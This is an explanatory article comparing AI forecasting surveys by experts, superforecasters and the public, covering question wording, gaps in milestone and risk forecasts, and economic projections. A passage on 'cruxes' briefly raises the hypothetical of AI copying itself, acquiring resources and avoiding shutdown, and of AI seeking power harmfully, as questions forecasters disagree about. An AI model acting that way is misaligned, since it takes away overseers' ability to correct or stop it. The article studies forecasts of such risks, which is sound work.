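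Superforecasters are plausibly less affected by wording, since they constantly practise with probabilities. Most of them got the mammogram problem wrong, but few would fail to notice that 1% is 1 in 100. The case for experts is weaker. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey worked on AI for a living, and many must have thought about its future before, yet asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the median wait they predicted. Knowing the subject evidently doesn't protect people from wording effects in general, although this effect was far smaller than the factor of 750,000.

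David Mathers, a superforecaster on the LEAP panel, became less willing to treat even well-designed expert surveys as strong evidence after being reminded of the extinction result. But he noted that one could make the same complaint about any survey that asks for percentages, and he doubted that such surveys were worthless. He wanted researchers to test more wordings.

Murphy argued that Bouchard was conflating two problems. In his view, the extinction result is about the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, while framing is mainly about how a question describes the event. A forecaster who gives an AI milestone a 23% chance would say "about 1 in 4" if asked for a "1 in X" answer, and it is hard to see why she would say 1 in millions. The format matters much more for people who think a milestone is nearly impossible, because their answers could plausibly be 1%, 0.1% or 0.0001%.

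FRI has since made finding better ways to forecast low probabilities a research priority. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online comment on those plans, proposes recalculating the XPT's forecasts after excluding forecasters who handle small probabilities badly, or giving them less weight. This would at least show whether the tournament's extinction figures depend on those forecasters.

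### Testing the wording of LEAP's scenarios

When Bouchard first criticised LEAP's scenario question, Benjamin Tereick replied that the answers showed no sign of a large framing effect. LEAP also asked other questions on which forecasters could predict very little progress. He argued that if the scenario descriptions had led forecasters to predict more advanced AI, their answers to the scenario question should conflict with their answers to the others, unless the descriptions had distorted those too.

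Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a wording effect from one version of a question. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, its result of 2047 would have looked sensible, and nobody could have told from the data that asking about "occupations" would add 69 years. She also complained that Tereick's argument could be used to excuse any result. If 95% of the panel's predicted votes had gone to the slow scenario, one could equally have said that the forecasters had seen through the framing.

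She is right that only a second version can measure the effect. Tereick's check still has some value, because a severe distortion would probably affect answers elsewhere in the survey. But LEAP's other questions concern particular benchmarks, industries or long-run effects, so only a very large clash would stand out.

Murphy accepted in November 2025 that framing "absolutely could be at play". He wrote that LEAP was including tests of wording and the survey environment, and that FRI would share more later.

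Of the tests on AI experts, the one closest to varying the detail of a scenario concerns extinction. AI Impacts used three wordings in 2023, each with between 655 and 1,321 responses:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
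| AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the version that names it describes a narrower event and should get a probability no higher than the other version's. It got a higher one, as did the Istanbul scenario that mentioned a Soviet invasion of Poland. The jump in the median from 5% to 10% probably exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the mean rose by only about three points. Adding a time limit also narrows the event, and the mean fell slightly in that case, as it should.

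This is some evidence that naming a cause makes an AI outcome seem more likely to experts. But the added detail was a single phrase, and the outcome was a catastrophe rather than a set of capabilities. None of these tests varied the amount of detail in a description of rapid AI progress. Karger's later survey on growth and jobs didn't either, since it reused LEAP's descriptions.

A proper test would randomly split a panel in two, show one half LEAP's four paragraphs on rapid progress and the other half a one-sentence summary, and ask both how likely that scenario is. A third version could add the obstacles AI would have to overcome, to check whether mentioning them lowers the estimates. With about 140 experts in each group and answers as widely spread as those in LEAP's first wave, the test could probably detect a difference of six or seven percentage points.

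## How far experts and superforecasters differ on AI milestones

In both the XPT and LEAP, experts and superforecasters answered identically worded questions, so differences in the descriptions they read can't explain gaps between their forecasts. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, and much less danger from it. In LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, the two groups mostly agreed. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones slightly sooner than experts did.

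### The gap in 2022

Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts on most of the XPT's long-run questions, and the groups differed most on AI. One question asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. These were the median answers:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
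|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The groups disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would. Experts gave it nearly a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and superforecasters gave it about 20%, but both groups thought it likely by 2100. The figures for AI specialists come from only five people, so one or two different answers could have changed them substantially.

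The two groups still differed widely on the risk of catastrophe, even in forecasts that ran to 2100. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then, while the median AI specialist gave 12%. For nuclear weapons, superforecasters gave 4% and specialists in that field gave 8%.

Both groups expected slower progress than a simple extrapolation of trends suggested. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with a model from the research group Epoch AI. With its default settings, which extend historical trends, the model gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036. Epoch's staff didn't consider this their overall forecast. "Transformative AI" also usually means AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, which isn't quite what Bostrom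 would be affirming.

### LEAP's first three waves

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from 14 questions where it was clear which answers meant more AI progress. Most questions covered several years and percentiles, and each combination counted as a separate forecast. For each forecast, they used a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher than another's. They called a difference significant if two groups with identical views would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

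| Compared with experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 69% | 9% |
| Predicted less progress | 26% | 71% |
| Predicted more progress | 4% | 21% |

For superforecasters, these percentages correspond to 47, 18 and 3 forecasts. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 68 tests, so 21 is good evidence that the groups differed. But a few questions account for many of the 21. Six of the 18 forecasts in which superforecasters predicted less progress come from the question about self-driving cars, and all three in which they predicted more come from one question about drugs.

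The median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, extended the recent growth rate to reach 17.3%, much closer to the expert median. Compared with experts, superforecasters also expected AI to use less electricity and have less impact on society.

Superforecasters and experts predicted what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2040, the median superforecaster predicted 45% and the median expert 25%. The two groups' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 didn't differ significantly.

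Murphy and colleagues measured these gaps with a statistic called Cliff's δ. If every expert is paired with every superforecaster, δ is the share of pairs in which the expert predicts more progress, minus the share in which the superforecaster does. It was 0.37 for self-driving cars in 2030 and −0.23 for drugs in 2040. Across all 68 forecasts it was 0.098, a small difference. If there were no ties, the expert would predict more progress in about 55% of pairs and the superforecaster in 45%.

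The 69% figure makes the groups look more alike than they were, because LEAP has few superforecasters and the tests can miss moderate gaps. If two groups of sizes *m* and *n* hold the same views, the standard error of δ is about

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (3*mn*))

With the second wave's 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, the standard error of δ is 0.083, so δ has to be beyond about ±0.16 to count as significant. When the experts are compared with 1,022 members of the public instead, the threshold falls to about ±0.08. Part of the contrast between 69% and 9% in the table therefore comes from the size of the public sample. The public did differ more from the experts than the superforecasters did, but the gap in δ (0.16 against 0.098) is smaller than those percentages suggest.

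Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave very similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the tests would have missed moderate differences between them.

### Disagreement among the experts

Experts disagreed with one another much more than they disagreed with superforecasters. A quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. One panelist saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

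The split between disagreement and uncertainty rests on a standard result about variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If every forecaster's probability curve gets equal weight, then

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

Among LEAP's experts, 49% of the total variance in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Even if they had all given the same central forecasts, about half of the variance would have remained. A simple example gives a similar split. Suppose one forecaster expects 40 millimetres of rain and another expects 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. Each forecast has a variance of 100, and the variance between the two means is also 100, so uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total.

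Among the public, uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variance. The public's views may have varied more than the experts', or members of the public may have given ranges that were too narrow.

The question about self-driving cars had one of the largest gaps between experts and superforecasters, but the groups still overlapped. The middle half of experts' central forecasts for 2030 ran from 10% to 40%, and the middle half of superforecasters' ran from 3% to 25%. If both groups are weighted equally and their combined curves are treated as bell-shaped, the gap between the groups accounts for roughly 6% of the total variance. The rest comes from disagreement within each group and each person's own uncertainty. On the question about drugs, the median superforecaster answered 45%, which was within the middle half of experts' answers (10% to 50%).

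In their survey on growth and jobs, Karger and colleagues similarly found that differences between economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public were small compared with the disagreement within each group. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

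Telling both groups to assume the same AI capabilities can also bring their forecasts closer together. In a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, with and without assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. With that assumption, both groups gave higher estimates and their medians moved closer together, to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Assuming superhuman scores on METR's day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many in both groups already expected this by 2027.

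### Revisions by the spring of 2026

In the eighth wave of its survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they changed society. Credit cards are at level 7, the "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

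Panelists divide 100% among the levels, which gives each person an average expected level. Someone who puts half on level 7 and half on level 8, for example, expects 7.5. FRI compared the answers of people who had completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
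| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025, superforecasters were about midway between the public and the experts. Over the next nine months, the gap between superforecasters and experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely also changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9, and the rise in each group would be too large to be chance. But LEAP has only about 60 superforecasters, so chance could explain why they moved 0.19 further than the experts.

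Superforecasters also expected some specific milestones sooner. Their median date was two years earlier than the experts' for eight-hour software tasks and three years earlier for AGI (2047 versus 2050). The gap on AGI is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by how people performed in 2025. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A footnote in FRI's summary gives a different definition, under which AI must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best person is harder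 than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so the two definitions could produce different dates. Panelists are more likely to have read the longer definition, because it is about as detailed as LEAP's questions usually are.

Those dates also assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median panelist in both groups gave that an 80% chance. For experts, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

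By the same arithmetic, superforecasters gave AGI slightly more than a 40% chance by 2050, about twice their figure in the XPT. The experts' 40% is close to the 45.5% from 2022. The two projects had different participants, definitions and judges of whether AGI exists, but the gap seems to have closed mainly because superforecasters raised their forecasts.

None of these dates is a forecast of LEAP's rapid scenario, which also requires highly capable robots. FRI asked about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario separately in the same wave but didn't include the answers in its published highlights.

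In an earlier wave, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment objected to how FRI described the superforecasters' answers. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) rejects the word "bullish" and argues that the full report was much more nuanced than FRI's blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in how soon people expect AI to replace them. Its complaint is still a reason to compare the groups' actual numbers rather than rely on one-word summaries.

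### Risks and benefits in the later waves

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Both also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

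The XPT's gap on extreme risks may still exist, because a person could easily think that an event that kills 50 people is likely and that one that kills a tenth of humanity is almost impossible. The ninth wave included a question about the larger catastrophe. The median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid. FRI's highlights don't give the superforecasters' figures, so we can't tell from them whether superforecasters still see much less danger than experts.

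The tenth wave, in June and July, covered AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts and superforecasters both estimated that American chatbot users would need to be paid about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026. Both groups expected this to rise to $1,500 by 2030 if progress was rapid.

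Experts and superforecasters differed more on health. The median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected rapid progress to reduce deaths, but by less.

### Comparison with the public

The public usually expects the least progress, but superforecasters aren't always between the public and the experts. These are median forecasts:

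| Question | Survey | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 2025 | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| AI-discovered share of sales from recently approved US drugs in 2040 | 2025 | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
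| Major AI harm event by 2050 | 2026 | 70% | 62% | 35% |

Superforecasters were more cautious than the public about self-driving cars, but they gave the highest or earliest forecast on the other four questions. They were therefore not sceptical about AI in general, even in 2025. Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed with the public in their forecasts for the end of 2026, but differed from it by seven to nine years on when AI would reach eight-hour tasks. Short-range forecasts start from the same recent measurement, which leaves less room for disagreement.

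### Company leaders and the AI Futures Project

The heads of leading AI companies expected much faster progress than either group. Murphy and colleagues collected several of their predictions:

- In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.
- In the same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
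- In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five.

Hassabis's range ends in 2035, four years before the date by which the median LEAP expert gave AGI a 25% chance. The comparison is loose because the leaders had different ideas of AGI and none specified a test as detailed as LEAP's. But their definitions would have to differ greatly from LEAP's to explain a gap of 15 to 20 years.

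In 2025, the median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. By contrast, Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, replied "Your estimates are about right" to someone who had written that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

LEAP's industry panelists made much the same forecasts as its economists, so the disagreement isn't simply between the AI industry and everyone else. However, only a small share of the panel worked at the top AI labs, and people there may agree with their chief executives more than the industry panelists do.

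The AI Futures Project's forecasts are closer to those of the company leaders than to LEAP's. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. After an update in May 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, still gave 2027 a substantial probability. LEAP's nearest milestone, 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, is far less demanding, yet the median superforecaster didn't expect it until 2028.

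Even at the slower pace the project calculated in early 2026, superintelligence would arrive by about mid-2030. Superintelligence is a higher standard than LEAP's AGI, which the median superforecaster expected in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

Part of the gap concerns measurable progress. *AI 2027*'s original pace implied 120-hour tasks for the end of 2026, about 35 times as long as LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted. But people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland, whose median date for AGI was at one point about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch, a crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. LEAP's panelists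 seem closer to Erdil here, because they expected AI to handle a full day's programming by 2028 or 2030 but still put AGI about 20 years later.

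## Why experts and superforecasters differ

When the XPT's results came out in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that its superforecasters may have seen little danger in AI because they hadn't had time to think about it. He thought that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI causing human extinction, and that even a smart person might not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. He added that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who make robot arms.

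By then, FRI had already run a project that gave participants much more time.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the Effective Altruism community.

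For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. "Existential catastrophe" meant only human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
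|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The groups persuaded each other even less than this small movement suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement or misunderstanding, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the long run, and different worldviews. They found moderate evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding. The participants worked hard, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This answers Alexander fairly well, at least for these 22 people.

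People in other fields also change their minds slowly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could often look at the results of new studies, while the participants in FRI's project relied mostly on arguments because nobody can yet observe the outcome they disagreed about.

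### Questions that could settle the matter by 2030

The participants looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of the disagreement didn't depend on anything they expected to learn by 2030. The crux that would most narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one person from each group, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

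The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but they would worry if AI demonstrated these abilities. The concerned participants would worry less if AI improved for years without demonstrating them.

Some questions were quite informative for one person without bringing the two groups much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical participants, each of whom gives some event a 20% chance:

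| Participant | Estimate now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Learning these answers would be 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For at least half of the participants in each group, at least one question was this informative or more.

Questions that would close the gap are hard to find for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is an average of what she would believe after each possible answer. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, and one of them would remain more worried either way, the expected gap between them doesn't shrink. It can shrink only if they disagree about what the answer will be.

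Suppose a concerned participant gives a dangerous finding a 60% chance. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 35% with the finding and 10% without it, so her current estimate is 25%. A sceptic gives the finding a 10% chance and would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% with it and 0% without it, so his current estimate is 0.1%. Their estimates differ by 24.9 percentage points. If the true chance of the finding is 35%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap after they learn whether it occurred is 0.35 × 34 + 0.65 × 10, or 18.4 points. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if a single question could resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

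The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to either group, so correct forecasts of most milestones up to 2030 might not change anyone's mind about the risk.

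One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, rather than simply conform to it.

### Different dates for similar dangers

The groups were much closer about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, and concerned participants gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

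The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. It isn't entirely clear what they were forecasting, though. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question covered a world in which people choose to follow AI advisers that serve their interests.

The sceptics' 0.12% forecast didn't mean they expected AI to remain weak or harmless. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying call for the same policy response, because both are "too damn high".

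Rosenberg and colleagues identify four long-run disagreements between the groups: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. Only the first is mainly about the pace of AI progress.

### Speeding up AI research

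Conditional forecasts can separate beliefs about AI's capabilities from beliefs about their consequences. Suppose one group gives a capability a 60% chance and another gives it 20%, but both think it would lead to a crisis half the time and that no crisis would happen without it. The first group will put the chance of a crisis at 30% and the second at 10%. If told to assume the capability, both will say 50%. Groups that still differ after assuming the capability must disagree about its consequences, provided they imagine the same capability.

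In a 2025 pilot study with eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, METR and FRI examined whether AI that matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027 would make AI progress more than three times as fast. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. For example, if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold speed-up meant that effective compute would grow by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

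| What forecasters assumed | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption cut the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate from 8% to 18%. They seem to have differed from the experts mainly in doubting that AI would become this good at research so soon, and less over what would follow if it did. If they thought a speed-up was impossible without this capability, their estimates imply about a 44% chance of the capability (8 divided by 18).

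The same calculation for the experts gives 98%, which is hard to believe. They may have thought progress could speed up in other ways, or the medians of such a small group may be inconsistent with each other.

In another version, participants assumed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the AI experts thought a threefold speed-up was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups thought the most likely source of the speed-up was improvements made to models after their initial training, and the least likely was a faster build-up of computing hardware.

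The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR and FRI asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. The gap remained when forecasters assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. For example, tripling estimates of 0.3% and 18% would give 0.9% and 54%.

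The two groups seem to disagree about consequences, and they also imagined different capabilities. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The superforecasters also expected technical and physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. Forecasters can assume the same speed-up in effective compute and still disagree about what the resulting AI can do.

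Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in an AI-related field, and three others had done research in machine learning. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends. METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general, and that some of the medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Larger groups on AI research and development

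LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI research with far more people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups gave similar median forecasts:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
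| Share of new staff at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience, end of 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff have each reported a $10 billion valuation | 2032 | 2033 |

Both groups expected the data centres' capacity to more than double from its 2024 level of 36 gigawatts, and their forecasts for 2030 were statistically indistinguishable. When the groups differed in this wave, the experts tended to predict more progress.

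Many superforecasters were more optimistic than the typical expert about AI's programming ability. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. But a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by then. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Forecasters can give similar numbers for different reasons. Some thought a financial bubble was behind high company valuations and the rush to build data centres. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring. Two forecasters with these different views could make the same prediction for 2030 but completely different ones for later years.

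### Growth and jobs under rapid progress

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy staff, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy with and without assuming each of LEAP's three scenarios. The survey took eight hours on average. The forecasts in the last three columns assume rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Group | Mean probability of rapid progress | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
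|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 16.1% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 55% |
| General public | 18.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 58% |

About 62% of American adults are in the labour force now. Economists expected this to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, and about four points further if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues estimate that this four-point difference amounts to roughly 10 million jobs.

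None of the groups expected anything like the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed. In their rationales, economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

For the late 2040s, superforecasters expected slower growth than the AI staff did in every scenario. Their medians were 2.2%, 2.6% and 4.0% for slow, moderate and rapid progress, compared with 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. Weighting these by each group's average scenario probabilities gives 2.6% for superforecasters and 3.7% for the AI staff. If the AI staff had used the superforecasters' probabilities, their figure would still have been 3.5%. At most about a seventh of the gap therefore comes from different views about AI progress up to 2030. (This is rough, because it combines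 medians with means.)

The rest of the gap may reflect different expectations about AI progress rather than about economics. The scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030, so a forecast for the late 2040s also depends on how much AI improves after that. One economist expected all three scenarios to converge on the same AI capabilities by 2050. For 2025–2029, when the scenarios specify AI's abilities much more closely, superforecasters and AI staff both predicted 3.7% growth under rapid progress.

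The groups also expected AI to spread at different speeds. Assuming rapid AI progress, superforecasters thought generative AI would assist with 33% of American working hours in 2050, while the AI staff said 60%. At least part of this disagreement is about how fully employers and workers will use what AI can do.

### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues also tested what forecasters within each group disagree about. They were responding to Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about AI and not about economics. They treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario and rapid progress as the other, and then split the variance in growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

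| Source of variance | Economists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Forecasters disagreed far more about economic growth within a scenario than about the probability of rapid progress, so Karger and colleagues conclude that they mainly disagree about AI's economic effects. Most of the variance, though, came from forecasters' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

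The result depends on how much forecasters think rapid progress would change the economy. In this method, disagreement about the scenario's probability contributes

variance of the forecasters' probabilities × (difference in average growth between the scenarios)²

The economists' results imply that rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, and their probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Their disagreement about that probability therefore accounts for 0.08² × 1², or 0.0064, of the total variance of 2.23. If they had all thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same disagreement would have contributed 0.64, which is more than the 0.36 that comes from their disagreement about growth within a scenario.

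Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the industry's most extreme views. So Cunningham could be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy, even though these economists mainly disagree about AI's effects.

Karger and colleagues also concede that two people may imagine different AI when they read the same scenario, which would make a disagreement about capabilities look like one about economics. Forecasters who departed from the text usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Because most of them did so in the same direction, the researchers think these differences in interpretation had a limited effect.

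### Comparing the survey with LEAP

Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, whereas LEAP's first wave asked for vote shares. They also showed respondents LEAP's preliminary averages, including 22.3% for the rapid scenario. This could have anchored the answers, although every group's average probability for that scenario was lower.

In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shortened version of the new survey, which makes for a fairer comparison. These are the median probabilities of rapid progress:

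| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| All experts | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |

LEAP reused the survey's questions, so their wording probably doesn't explain the difference. Karger and colleagues suggest that the samples differed or that forecasts had risen over time. LEAP collected answers from 9 February to 2 March, while most of the other survey's fieldwork took place earlier, starting in October 2025.

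The two surveys' economic forecasts were more alike. Under rapid progress, the median expert in LEAP predicted 4.0% annual growth for 2025–2029, compared with 3.5% in the first survey. LEAP also found a gap between groups in forecasts for the late 2040s. Its AI industry and policy staff predicted 6.0% growth under rapid progress, while its superforecasters predicted 3.4%. This makes it less likely that the gap in the first survey was due to chance in a small sample.

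### Base rates and mechanisms

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration relied on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. The world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived many new technologies, so they saw little reason to expect a sudden extinction this century. They also distrusted arguments with many logical steps, because such arguments have a poor reputation as forecasts and any step could be wrong. They thought it better to wait for AI to demonstrate a dangerous ability than to infer one from theory.

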